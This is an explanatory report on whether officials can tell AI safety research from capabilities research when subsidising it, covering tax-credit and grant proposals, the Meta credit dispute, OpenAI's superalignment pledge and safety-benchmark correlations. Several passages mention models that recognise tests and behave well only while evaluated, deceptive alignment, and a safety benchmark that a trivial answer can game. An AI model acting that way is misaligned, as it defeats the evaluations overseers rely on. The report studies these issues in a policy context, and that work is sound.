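# Can governments tell AI safety research from capabilities research when awarding subsidies?

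## What a government would have to check

AI safety research is meant to reduce the harm that AI systems may cause, while capabilities research is meant to make them do more, or do it better or more cheaply. AI companies do both, and several proposals would have governments pay them to do more safety research. These include a 25% tax credit, proposed in the *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), and grants in a US House bill, H.R. 6402, summarised on congress.wiki. Under any of them, an official would have to decide whether the work behind a company's claim or application deserved public money.

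### One technique with two purposes

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction, and capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. Both are properties of a system, so a government can at least try to test for them. Research is harder to classify, because whether a project counts as safety research depends on what its researchers are trying to achieve.

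Some cases are easy to classify. In red-teaming, testers search for inputs that make a model misbehave. It is safety research when a team spends a month trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, so that the developer can block the prompts that work. Rewarding a model for every correct answer to a large set of mathematics problems, so that it will solve harder ones, is capabilities research.

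Other projects are both safety and capabilities research, and the usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters mark down harmful answers, the model gives fewer of them. But raters also rate correct and useful answers highly, so the same training makes a better product. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that researchers first developed the technique for safety, but that it also makes systems more likely to respond helpfully. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a model that has only been through the first stage of training often behaves erratically and follows instructions badly, and human feedback makes it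 more usable. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it used the technique to make its models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned".

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls the second effect "capabilities externalities", meaning gains in general ability that are a by-product of work on a safety goal. The paper argues that because users prefer smarter models, using human feedback to train a model to satisfy them can amount to making it smarter.

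Officials cannot solve the problem by excluding such work. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, with 31 papers, was about better ways of using human feedback. A subsidy that excluded this group would miss much of what the companies publish as safety research, but one that included it would pay for some product development. Researchers disagree about how far careful measurement could separate safety research from capabilities research. Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary, while *Safetywashing* (2024) treats safety as something researchers can define separately from general capabilities.

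### Who decides, and when

Suppose an invented company, Northmere AI, spends $40 million in a year on what it calls safety research. A deduction lowers taxable income, while a credit lowers the tax itself, as USAFacts' *Tax credit vs. tax deduction* explains. At the US federal corporate rate of 21%, deducting $40 million would save Northmere $8.4 million. A $40 million credit would save it the full amount, so legislatures usually set a credit at a fraction of qualifying expenditure, meaning the spending that the rules accept as a basis for payment. At 25%, Northmere's credit would be $10 million.

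Northmere can generally deduct its employees' salaries whatever they work on, so an ordinary deduction gives the tax authority little reason to ask whether a project was about safety. A special credit for safety research makes that the central question, and the company answers it first. Northmere picks its projects, does the work and enters the total on its tax return, and the tax authority examines the claim afterwards, if at all. OECD's *R&D tax incentives* gives companies' freedom to choose their projects as one reason tax support is relatively easy to administer.

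An agency that awards grants reads each proposal and accepts or rejects it before paying anything, and it can tie payments to milestones. SSTI, a US non-profit that follows innovation policy, says the best grant programmes target specific activities and outcomes. The agency needs staff who can judge the proposals, and for frontier AI the applicants would like to hire the same people. *Effectiveness of R&D tax incentives in OECD economies*, a VoxEU column on company records from 20 countries, concludes that tax incentives work better for projects close to the market, and direct funding for research that may not immediately lead to new goods or services. A study of how models might learn to deceive their developers isn't aimed at a product, so this evidence suggests a grant would suit it better.

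A tax credit claim can take years to resolve. In 2013 Meta counted $4.1 billion of stock options that Mark Zuckerberg had exercised as a research expense, arguing that he had helped invent software such as Facebook's News Feed. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is still trying to recover $355 million in tax savings, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in *How Meta Uses A.I. Data Centres to Avoid Billions in Federal Taxes* (Heer, 2026).

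### Four questions about one claim

Northmere's $40 million raises four separate questions:

1. Did the work happen?
2. Is it of the subsidised kind?
3. Would it have happened without the subsidy?
4. Did it achieve anything?

Fabrication is claiming a subsidy for work or output that never existed. Northmere would be fabricating if $3 million of its claim were for red-team tests that a contractor billed for but never ran. Tax inspectors are familiar with this problem, and they can compare the invoices with bank transfers, staff records and logs of computer use without knowing much about AI.

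Relabelling means reporting real spending under a subsidised heading where it does not belong. Suppose Northmere employs engineers who use human ratings to make its model better at writing software, and reports their $15 million cost as research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. An inspector who checked only documents would pass the claim, because the engineers exist and their payslips are genuine. To reject it, the government would have to establish what the ratings were for, and Northmere could truthfully reply that its raters also marked down code with security holes.

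A current dispute over the US research credit gives an idea of how such an argument runs. *Meta tells the IRS its AI data centres are experiments* (Dina, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that for two years Meta has classified its AI data centres as "pilot models" and claimed the credit on the chips inside them. *Como a Meta usa data centers de IA para reduzir bilhões em impostos* (2026), the Portuguese version of the article in Folha de S.Paulo, explains that companies may claim for supplies only if they are testing them in an experiment, and that most large claims are for the wages of researchers and engineers. Meta's total credit, for all the research it claims, rose from $700 million in 2023 to $3.9 billion in 2025. The dispute is about what the chips are for, not whether Meta bought them. *Meta's Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers*, from ITEP, a think tank that campaigns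 against corporate tax breaks, objects that the credit should not subsidise whatever equipment a company needs to do business. Meta answers that it uses incentives Congress established decades ago, but it declined to tell the *Times* what made the data centres experimental. It has also warned investors in its filings that the IRS could overturn the savings. The claim is still contested, so it would be premature to call it relabelling.

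Additionality is the condition that the company would not have done the subsidised work without the subsidy. Say that Northmere would have spent $36 million on safety research in any case. The $10 million credit then bought $4 million of extra research, or 40 cents for each dollar of public money:

(spending with the subsidy − spending without it) ÷ cost of the subsidy = (40 − 36) ÷ 10 = 0.4

An inspector can find every number in this sum except the 36, which is what Northmere would have spent without the subsidy. Northmere's own managers may not know it. Economists estimate such figures statistically, by comparing many companies that receive more or less generous support. SSTI quotes one such analysis by Silvia Appelt and her co-authors, who used 17 years of data from 36 OECD members and 11 other economies. They found that direct support such as grants may add slightly more research, on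 average, than tax incentives do. That average can help a legislature choose between the two, but an inspector can't use it to determine whether Northmere would have hired its red team anyway. There are also too few developers of the most capable models for a good statistical comparison among them.

An official can look at a company's other reasons for doing the work. Delaney and colleagues consider reputation, regulation and the usefulness of the resulting product. By these criteria, companies have strong reasons to pay for work on human feedback themselves, because it makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend users and embarrass the company. Delaney and colleagues also identified three areas with few or no company papers and little prospect of stronger commercial incentives: the risks that arise when AI systems interact with each other; the design of systems that are safe from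 the start, for example with formal proofs of how they will behave; and "model organisms", small models in which researchers deliberately produce deception or other bad behaviour to study it. Subsidies for these areas seem more likely to fund research that would not otherwise exist. Delaney and colleagues based their assessment on papers published up to July 2024 and their own reading of corporate incentives, so a government would have to redo the exercise before relying on it.

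Whether the work achieved anything is a different sort of question, because honest research often fails. Folha de S.Paulo recounts that Congress created the US research credit to encourage companies to invest in inventions that might never succeed commercially. If Northmere's red team finds no dangerous behaviour, the model may be safe or the testers may be bad at finding it.

A government could pay only for results, but safety results are hard to interpret. A model's score on a safety test may go up simply because the model has become more capable in general. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* argues that greater capability can help or harm safety, so a better score does not by itself prove that total risk has fallen. Bengio and colleagues report that models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and a model that can do this may behave well only during tests.

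### Where the money goes

Money is fungible, so a subsidy for safety research can pay for capabilities research even when every line of a company's claim is true. If Northmere would have spent $36 million on safety anyway, and it now receives $10 million from the government and spends $40 million on safety, only $30 million of that is in effect its own money. It can spend the $6 million it saves on chips for a more capable model.

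Requiring Northmere to spend the subsidy on safety would change nothing, because the company could comply and cut its own safety spending by the same amount. Paying only for safety spending above the previous year's level would work better, but it would also give Northmere a reason to relabel more of its existing projects as safety research.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) argue in *Racing to Safety* that an advantage of tax incentives is that they can make safety research profitable while leaving capabilities research profitable too. That may be enough for a government that only wants more safety research, but the spare $6 million matters a good deal if the government also wants safety to gain ground on capabilities. The subsidy still gives Northmere a reason to do more safety research, since a 25% credit cuts the cost of each further dollar of it to 75 cents. The company records behind the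 VoxEU column suggest that research tax incentives raise business research overall, but they don't show whether a credit for one kind of research would draw effort away from another kind in the same company.

### Ways of checking

Governments can check claims like Northmere's in several ways. In a random audit, inspectors fully check a random sample of claims, which lets them estimate how common false claims are among all claims. In a risk-based audit, they check claims that look suspicious, for example because a company's reported safety spending tripled in a year. This usually finds more false claims for the same effort, but it gives inspectors a poor idea of how many there are among the claims they didn't check.

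A private verifier is a firm, usually paid by the claimant, that attests that a claim is true. A strict verifier may lose customers. Dina reports that the auditor EY signed off on Meta's data-centre plan and has since pitched the approach to other companies. This is a mild example of the problem, although checking a company's accounts is a different job from verifying a claim for the government.

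Under expert certification, a technical agency separate from the tax authority decides whether an activity is the kind being subsidised. Clawback, which US tax law calls recapture, requires a recipient to repay the subsidy if a condition isn't met. For instance, Northmere might have to return its credit if it closed its safety team the year after collecting it.

### Why older subsidies are a guide

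Legislators could draw on tax authorities' decades of experience in deciding whether a company's costs were research or ordinary business. The US research credit dates from 1981, and OECD's *Tax incentives for research and development* describes such incentives as a widely used tool, which several governments offer alongside grants. These decisions involve large sums, and companies have well-paid advisers to argue their side. The US corporate credit cost $22 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to a Joint Committee on Taxation figure that ITEP cites.

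Subsidies for cleaner coal, carbon storage and biofuel resemble subsidies for AI safety in that the government pays for a benefit that goes largely to the public, so the company's customers have little reason to check that the company delivers it. Claimants can invent output, label ordinary production as green, or collect money for what they would have done anyway.

The green subsidies are easier to check than a subsidy for AI safety research would be, because inspectors can often measure pollution. An instrument in a chimney can record how much mercury leaves a power plant, and a meter on a pipe can record how much carbon dioxide goes underground, whatever the owner's intentions. Inspectors have no such way to measure the purpose of a research project. If one Northmere team collected human ratings to make its model less harmful and another collected them to make it more popular, the payroll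 and computer logs could look the same.

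## Proposed tax credits for AI safety research

In March 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a 25% tax credit for company spending on "AI security research and responsible development". The US Treasury and the IRS would run it. They could consult technical agencies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), about definitions, but wouldn't have to. The credit would expire after ten years, partly so that Congress would review whether it had worked.

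To qualify, a company would have to spend more on AI safety research than it did the year before. It would also have to publish its findings, with redactions for security, and maintain a public policy on how it assesses risks, oversees its systems and responds to incidents.

Publication would let outside researchers judge the research, but a paper rarely shows how much the work behind it cost. A company could publish ten good safety papers and still have spent half of its claimed budget on something else. Requiring a public policy would change little at the largest companies, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had one, as ARI's Iskandar Haykel notes in *AI Security Tax Incentives*. Keeping out false claims would therefore depend on the spending rule and the definition of qualifying research.

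### What $40 million would earn

Haykel illustrates the credit with an invented developer called Matrix, which has $1 billion of income before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. He takes 25% of the $40 million and gets $10 million, which he calls "the tax-exempt portion" that Matrix may use to reduce its tax. But exempting $10 million of income is worth much less than a $10 million credit. At the 21% federal rate, the two work out as follows:

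| Treatment of the $10 million | Matrix's tax bill | Saving | Saving per dollar of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | $210 million | none | none |
| Tax-exempt income | $207.9 million | $2.1 million | 5.25 cents |
| True tax credit | $200 million | $10 million | 25 cents |

Haykel calls the incentive a credit elsewhere and offers the exemption only as an example of how to apply it, so ARI may well have meant the larger sum. A statute would have to specify which. The exemption is worth about 5 cents on the dollar, so it is unlikely to change many research budgets. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a forum post, considers an extra deduction of half of each safety researcher's salary. That would be worth 10.5 cents per dollar of salary, about twice as much as the exemption, but the post still finds more problems than benefits.

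A developer that runs at a loss owes no income tax, so neither version would help it immediately. Haykel suggests that the credit could be refundable, so that the government pays the company in cash, or transferable, so that the company can sell it to another taxpayer. Either change would extend the incentive to loss-making developers, but it would also attract people with no real business, who gain nothing from a credit that only reduces a tax bill.

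A bigger flaw is that the rule requiring spending to rise works as a threshold. In Haykel's example, once Matrix spends more than it did last year, the 25% applies to all $40 million. The credit can therefore subsidise existing research, although Haykel says the rule ensures that it rewards new research instead.

Suppose Matrix spent $39 million on safety research last year and spends the same this year. It gets no credit. If it relabels $1 million of product work as safety research, its reported spending rises to $40 million and a true credit pays it $10 million. If it relabelled another $1 million each year, its reported spending would reach $49 million in the credit's tenth year, and it would collect $111.25 million in total without doing any more safety research.

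A credit paid only on the increase would remove most of that reward. Matrix would get 25% of $1 million, which is $250,000 a year, or $2.5 million over the decade.

That version also has a drawback, because each year's spending becomes the next year's baseline. If Matrix really did raise its safety budget from $39 million to $49 million and kept it there, it would receive $2.5 million in the first year and nothing afterwards. Over ten years, that would be a subsidy of 2.5 cents per dollar on $100 million of extra research. Congress could fix the baseline at a single past year's spending, which would restore the full 25 cents for each extra dollar. But a fast-growing company's spending would soon exceed a fixed baseline, and the company would then receive money for growth that had nothing to do with the credit.

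All of these versions need a reliable figure for the starting year, when no company had to define safety research for tax purposes. Matrix would gain by defining it narrowly for that year and broadly for the new one.

### Eight broad areas

ARI lists eight areas of qualifying research. The last column of the table below gives examples of ordinary product work that a company could plausibly put under each.

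| Area | What ARI would include | Product work that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| AI security | Protection against adversarial attacks and unauthorised access | Securing customers' accounts |
| AI alignment | Making systems align with human values | Using human ratings to make a chatbot more useful |
| Transparency | Ways to interpret and explain what a model does | Tools for finding out why a product gives wrong answers |
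| AI governance | Oversight frameworks and risk management | Routine legal compliance |
| Data privacy | Methods that preserve privacy | Privacy features that business customers demand |
| AI safety | Robustness and fail-safe mechanisms | Helping a coding agent recover from errors |
| Bias and fairness | Finding and reducing discriminatory outcomes | Better speech recognition for accents in a new market |
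| Human-AI collaboration | Effective ways for people and AI to interact | An editor whose suggestions programmers accept more often |

Robustness generally means that a system keeps working under unusual or hostile conditions. A safety team might want a model to keep refusing to help with a biological weapon, however cleverly someone phrases the request. A product team might want a flight-booking agent to keep working when an airline redesigns its website. Both teams are improving robustness, but customers will pay for the second team's work without a subsidy.

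"Human-AI collaboration" is even looser. An experiment might test how an AI agent should present its plans to a human supervisor. This is safety research if the researchers want supervisors to notice dangerous steps, but product design if they want users to approve plans faster, which could make oversight worse. Both versions might use the same screens and volunteers, and both would be research on what ARI calls "effective human-AI interaction".

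Haykel describes the list as deliberately expansive. A broad list reduces the risk of excluding useful work in a young field. But a broad list combined with a threshold that a single relabelled project can meet would leave the IRS very little ground for refusing a claim.

### The case for paying companies

The argument for a subsidy is that safety research has benefits its funder can't charge for, and governments commonly subsidise such activities. A company keeps much of the profit from a more capable model, while the public bears much of the harm if the model goes badly wrong. As a result, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write, AI labs spend tens to hundreds of dollars on capability for each dollar they spend on safety.

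Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that a tax credit makes sense even for wealthy AI companies, because the problem is how they allocate their resources. A research director with a new cluster of chips has to choose which team gets it, and a credit would make it cheaper to choose the safety team. Arbel models the proposal on the US tax credit for research on rare diseases, which was aimed at drug companies that already had plenty of money.

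A tax credit would need no new agency, since the IRS already examines companies' claims for research credits. It would also leave the choice of projects to company employees, who know far more than officials do about where their models fail.

These are good reasons to subsidise research that companies would otherwise neglect, but not to subsidise all eight of ARI's areas, because customers already pay for much of the security, privacy and usability work that would qualify.

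### OpenAI's 20% pledge

ARI's main example of underinvestment is a promise that OpenAI made in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (computing power) to the problem over the next four years.

Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports interviews with about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that the team never got close to 20% and that managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. Arbel puts the team's share of compute at 1% to 2%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request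 for comment.

It is hard to say how far OpenAI fell short, because nobody outside the company knew how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said even the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The total was ambiguous too. "Secured to date" fixed the amount at July 2023, while OpenAI kept buying more chips. If its computing power grew tenfold over the four years, 20% of the original stock would be 2% of what it had at the end.

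OpenAI later told US senators that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company and was still upholding it. The original announcement gives this some support, since OpenAI said there that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also said that the new team's work was in addition to existing efforts to make current products safer. If the chips used for those existing efforts counted towards the 20%, OpenAI could have kept its promise without giving the superalignment team any.

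A tax credit would improve on such a pledge in one respect, because the IRS could demand records and a company that lied to it would risk penalties. The IRS could use those records to establish how many chips each team used, but not which teams were doing safety research. A company could interpret ARI's eight areas broadly to count more of its work as safety research.

### Credits for customers and repayment after failures

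Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety* proposes a wider scheme that combines a credit for safety research with tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. The scheme would also recapture tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety projects.

Under the customer incentive, officials would certify products, so they would not have to judge what a researcher intended. Arbel suggests, for example, giving businesses a 10% credit on each token they buy from a certified provider. Tokens are the units of text by which companies charge for AI services. Foreign developers that wanted American customers would also have a reason to seek certification. Arbel compares this with tax breaks for efficient appliances, which led foreign manufacturers to redesign their products for the US market.

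AI safety is harder to certify than a refrigerator's electricity use, which a laboratory can measure with a meter. Arbel's criteria include resistance to deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal, and a model that can recognise a test might pass it. He accepts that a complete set of criteria may not exist yet and would start with common-sense requirements, updating them once or twice a year. The credits would also be much larger than those for research. Customers of a provider with $10 billion of certified sales would receive $1 billion in credits, a hundred times what Matrix could claim for its $40 million of research.

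In a review of an earlier version of the plan, the tax scholar Doron Narotzki explains that recapture would require a developer to return its tax benefits if its systems caused significant safety failures. The developer could also face a tax surcharge for foreseeable harm, such as damage to critical infrastructure. Officials could apply this rule without deciding what any project was for. But a company could relabel product work and keep its credit as long as it had no accident. An honest company might have to repay if its research failed. Companies would also have a new reason to hide incidents.

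Companies could still claim the research credit through safetywashing, which means presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. Arbel calls the difficulty of telling the two apart the most serious objection to such subsidies. He replies that companies already have enough incentive to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to design elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially at a risk to their reputation.

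This reply answers the concern about diversion, but a company can relabel its spending without an elaborate scheme. If Northmere reported the $15 million it spends on coding engineers as alignment research, a 25% credit would pay it $3.75 million. Its reputation would suffer only if somebody could show that the label was wrong. Meta's disputed claims for its data centres suggest that very rich companies will take contestable tax positions when the savings are large enough.

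The earlier paper, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), offered a more practical answer. The IRS would draw on its experience with research claims, require detailed safety documentation and use emerging industry benchmarks. Documentation would help against fabrication. Benchmarks are a weaker safeguard because, as Arbel himself notes, scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability.

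Narotzki reports that *Racing to Safety* acknowledges that there are no accepted metrics and that tax officials would probably need outside experts. The paper proposes starting with broad but verifiable categories of spending, such as staff training and adversarial testing, and refining them later, because waiting for perfect measures would favour capabilities in the meantime. That is a reasonable argument for starting early, though perhaps with a small programme. But confirming that the spending took place would not reveal whether a company had relabelled capabilities research as safety research. Arbel says that the paper also designs attestation and audit rules to address this problem, and the programme would have to rely mostly on those rules to catch relabelling.

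### When a subsidy could reduce safety

If some of the money did reach capabilities research, the damage might go beyond waste. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of developers racing to produce a powerful AI system. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. More performance gives it a better chance of winning the race, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone. The two are linked:

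performance: p = B × (performance compute)^β

safety: s = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ p^θ

Here, s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, while A and B measure how productive its compute is. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The key parameter, θ, describes how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable.

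Suppose cheaper compute leads a developer to double its spending on both safety and performance. Its safety odds are then multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds rise by about 19% if θ is 0.5 and fall by about 16% if θ is 1.5. In the second case, the extra performance does more harm than the extra safety work can offset. Jensen and colleagues found that, for identical developers, cheaper compute raises safety when θ is below α/β and lowers it when θ is above α/β.

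They also looked at subsidies for a single developer. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can't compete and the winner can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy for a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival often reduces overall safety, because the rival cuts corners to keep up.

Unlike any of these policies, a safety credit that worked perfectly would make only safety compute cheaper. If Matrix could claim 25% on capabilities work by calling it safety research, the credit would cut the price of both. That would make it more like the subsidy in the model, and a high θ could then make it harmful. Paying Matrix for safety work it would have done anyway wouldn't have this effect in the model, because developers there can already buy all the compute they want at the going price. But a real company short of cash might spend the money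 on more chips.

Congress can't use the model to determine which case applies, because Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ. They also tested their results numerically at many settings but didn't prove them in general, and they assume a single round of competition for a fixed prize. Still, the model undermines Arbel's claim that incentives of this kind have "little downside", at least for a credit that companies can easily claim on capabilities research.

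### Proposals in Congress

Supporters have also argued that a credit could pass when regulation could not. When ARI began lobbying Republicans to put its proposal in a budget package, Axios reported that they had almost no interest in new rules on AI. Arbel was still making this argument in April 2026, adding that senators could support a credit without having to defend restrictions on American companies.

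The argument has since weakened. In December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford) counted three serious bills that would set up a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) has also moved towards regulation, joining other groups in a September letter that asked Senate leaders for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". None of the bills is law, and a credit could still complement regulation. Arbel argues that subsidised research would help officials learn what a sensible safety standard should require.

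No tax credit for AI safety research is law, and recent tax proposals would mostly raise taxes on AI. In August 2026, Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* surveyed bills and drafts that would tax data centres or the use of AI, or end existing tax breaks. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists some bills that would subsidise related activities, including a 30% credit for training employees to use AI and a prize programme that could cover the safety and transparency of AI systems.

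The closest official proposal is a grant bill, H.R. 6402, which Representative Kevin Kiley introduced in December 2025 and the House referred to its science committee. The bill, *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (2025), does not define safe AI research. It would give the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government on science, a year to submit a detailed plan to Congress that must explain how the Academy would evaluate grant recipients and determine whether they had "achieved promised outcomes".

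## Whether AI safety research can be separated from capabilities research

A tax credit for AI safety research needs a definition that officials can use to accept or reject projects. Some researchers have looked for a dividing line by testing whether AI models become safer as they become more capable, and others have sorted published papers by topic. Grant agencies must decide which proposals count as safety research without waiting for either group to settle the matter.

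### Comparing safety with capability

*Safetywashing* compared the safety and capability scores of chat models available by mid-2024. Its researchers worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They reduced each model's 12 scores to a single capabilities score. To do this they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differ most. This one number captured about 71% of the variation between the models. Mixtral 8x22B, the strongest of the models they list, got 4.85, and the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B got −7.56.
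3. They ranked the same models on a safety benchmark, with the safest first, and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking by capability.

The measure in the last step is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here, n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of the differences are 1 and the other is 0, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings would give 100%, unrelated ones about 0%, and opposite ones −100%.

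Capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them as strongly looks much like another capability test. The researchers treated correlations below 40% as low.

| Area | What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Whether people, or an AI grader, prefer the model's answers | 62% to 79% |
| Truthfulness | Whether the model avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
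| Moral knowledge | Whether it recognises everyday ethical norms | 82% |
| Bias | Whether it relies on stereotypes or treats groups differently | −37% to 33% |
| Calibration | Whether it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident | 20% |
| Jailbreaks | Whether it resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −43% to −28% |
| Sycophancy | Whether it avoids simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
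| Weaponisation risk | Whether it lacks knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −88% to −81% |

The alignment figures are high because people tend to prefer the answers of more capable models. The figure for weaponisation risk is negative because a model loses points for every dangerous question it answers correctly. A bigger model usually knows more chemistry, including the chemistry of nerve agents, so its score falls unless someone removes or blocks that knowledge.

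The correlation for calibration depends on how calibration is measured. The 20% figure is the correlation between root mean square calibration error and models' accuracy on a general knowledge test. With the Brier score, another common measure of calibration, the correlation rises to 95.5%, because the Brier score also improves with accuracy. A company free to choose its own measure could therefore train a more accurate model and report the result as better calibration.

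### What a high correlation proves

Truthfulness scores have an 81% correlation with general ability, so ranking models by either gives nearly the same order. A government that paid for higher truthfulness scores would therefore largely be paying for larger models.

However, the correlation is across models, while an official has to classify research projects. Suppose a team at Northmere, the invented company from earlier sections, finds a training method that halves a chatbot's false statements about drug doses and changes nothing else. That is useful safety research, even if larger models across the industry also make fewer such mistakes. The correlation could also result from differences in developers' budgets. The developers with the most money can buy the most chips and hire the most people to rate answers, so their models may do well on both kinds of test for different reasons.

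A fairer test of a project would compare one model's safety and capability scores before and after applying the project's method. Some evidence suggests that targeted safety work can pass such a test. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, found that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability much more than gains in general capability would predict.

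Researchers in some fields already use before-and-after comparisons, but only by convention. *Safetywashing* gives the example of image recognition, where early work on robustness used measures that controlled for capability and later work went back to measures that didn't. A government could require the comparison as a condition of a subsidy. But an official who has to approve a project before it starts wouldn't have the results yet, and the company would probably know better than the official which tests would make its method look good.

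A high correlation also affects whether a subsidy is needed, because developers will probably fix a problem without one if it tends to disappear as models improve. *Safetywashing* advises safety researchers to work on problems that will persist. That is sensible advice for a field with few researchers, but a flaw that larger models would fix in three years can still hurt people in the meantime.

### Later studies

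The models in the 2024 study are now several generations old. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found much the same overlap. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more closely with capability than with scores on other tests of the same property. The results held for models released before and after October 2024.

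In one question from BBQ, a popular bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish when they release a model.

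Refusal was an exception and is easier to separate from general capability, because models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. A subsidy that rewarded refusal alone would therefore pay companies to make their chatbots less useful.

Safety tests can also be easy to game. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which shows a model records of what AI agents did and asks whether each was unsafe. About 52.7% of the records are. R-Judge's main score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score:

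F1 = 2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

That beats five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested, all of which could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

Wang and colleagues also show that a small sample can mislead. With seven models, they found that those better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge tended to be worse at refusing harmful tasks in another benchmark, with a correlation of −64%. With 18 models, the correlation was 2%. A government that wanted current figures would have a small sample, because only a few companies make the most capable models.

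The relationship between safety and capability can also change from one generation of models to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy in Google's Gemini models on a scale where higher is worse. In the 2.5 generation, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model (1.94 versus 1.71), but in the 3.0 generation it was slightly less sycophantic (1.46 versus 1.53). *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a review of many such results, reports that some safety properties improve with scale, some get worse, and many are flat or mixed. If Congress had based a list of qualifying topics on the 2024 correlations, the list might already need to change.

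Officials also should not insist that a good safety test be unrelated to capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may deserve a worse safety rating than GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, because GPT-5 could help someone design a weapon.

### How human feedback became a product

Learning from human feedback began as a response to a safety problem. Programmers usually trained a reinforcement learning system by writing a formula that rewarded it for success, and a formula that left something out could reward the wrong behaviour. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method that replaced the formula with human judgement. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one in each. About 900 of these choices taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify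 in a formula.

OpenAI then applied the method to text, first to summarizing and later to following instructions. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a small model trained with human feedback, to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. InstructGPT also made up facts less often. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its business customers, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which it had trained in nearly the same way.

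In 2017, an official reviewing research on training models on human preferences would have seen a simulated robot and a sincere safety purpose, and could reasonably have approved a subsidy. By 2023, every large developer had a commercial reason to do similar work, and research described this way would mostly have been product development.

Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback made AI safer overall. Christiano argued in 2023 that it probably did, because safety researchers needed to try the simplest solution before they could work on harder problems, and companies had other ways to make their models useful. Critics reply that the technique made AI profitable sooner and so attracted money for more capable models. Both arguments depend on what would have happened without the research, which an official could not have known in 2017 and could not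 establish today.

### Interpretability and red-teaming

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, for example which parts of it produce a refusal. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* describes an experiment in which researchers identified the parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) most important to a model's safety. Removing about 3% of the model's parameters badly damaged its safety but had little effect on its usefulness. This suggests that researchers can study some safety mechanisms without making the model better at anything else, although their findings would also help someone remove the safeguards.

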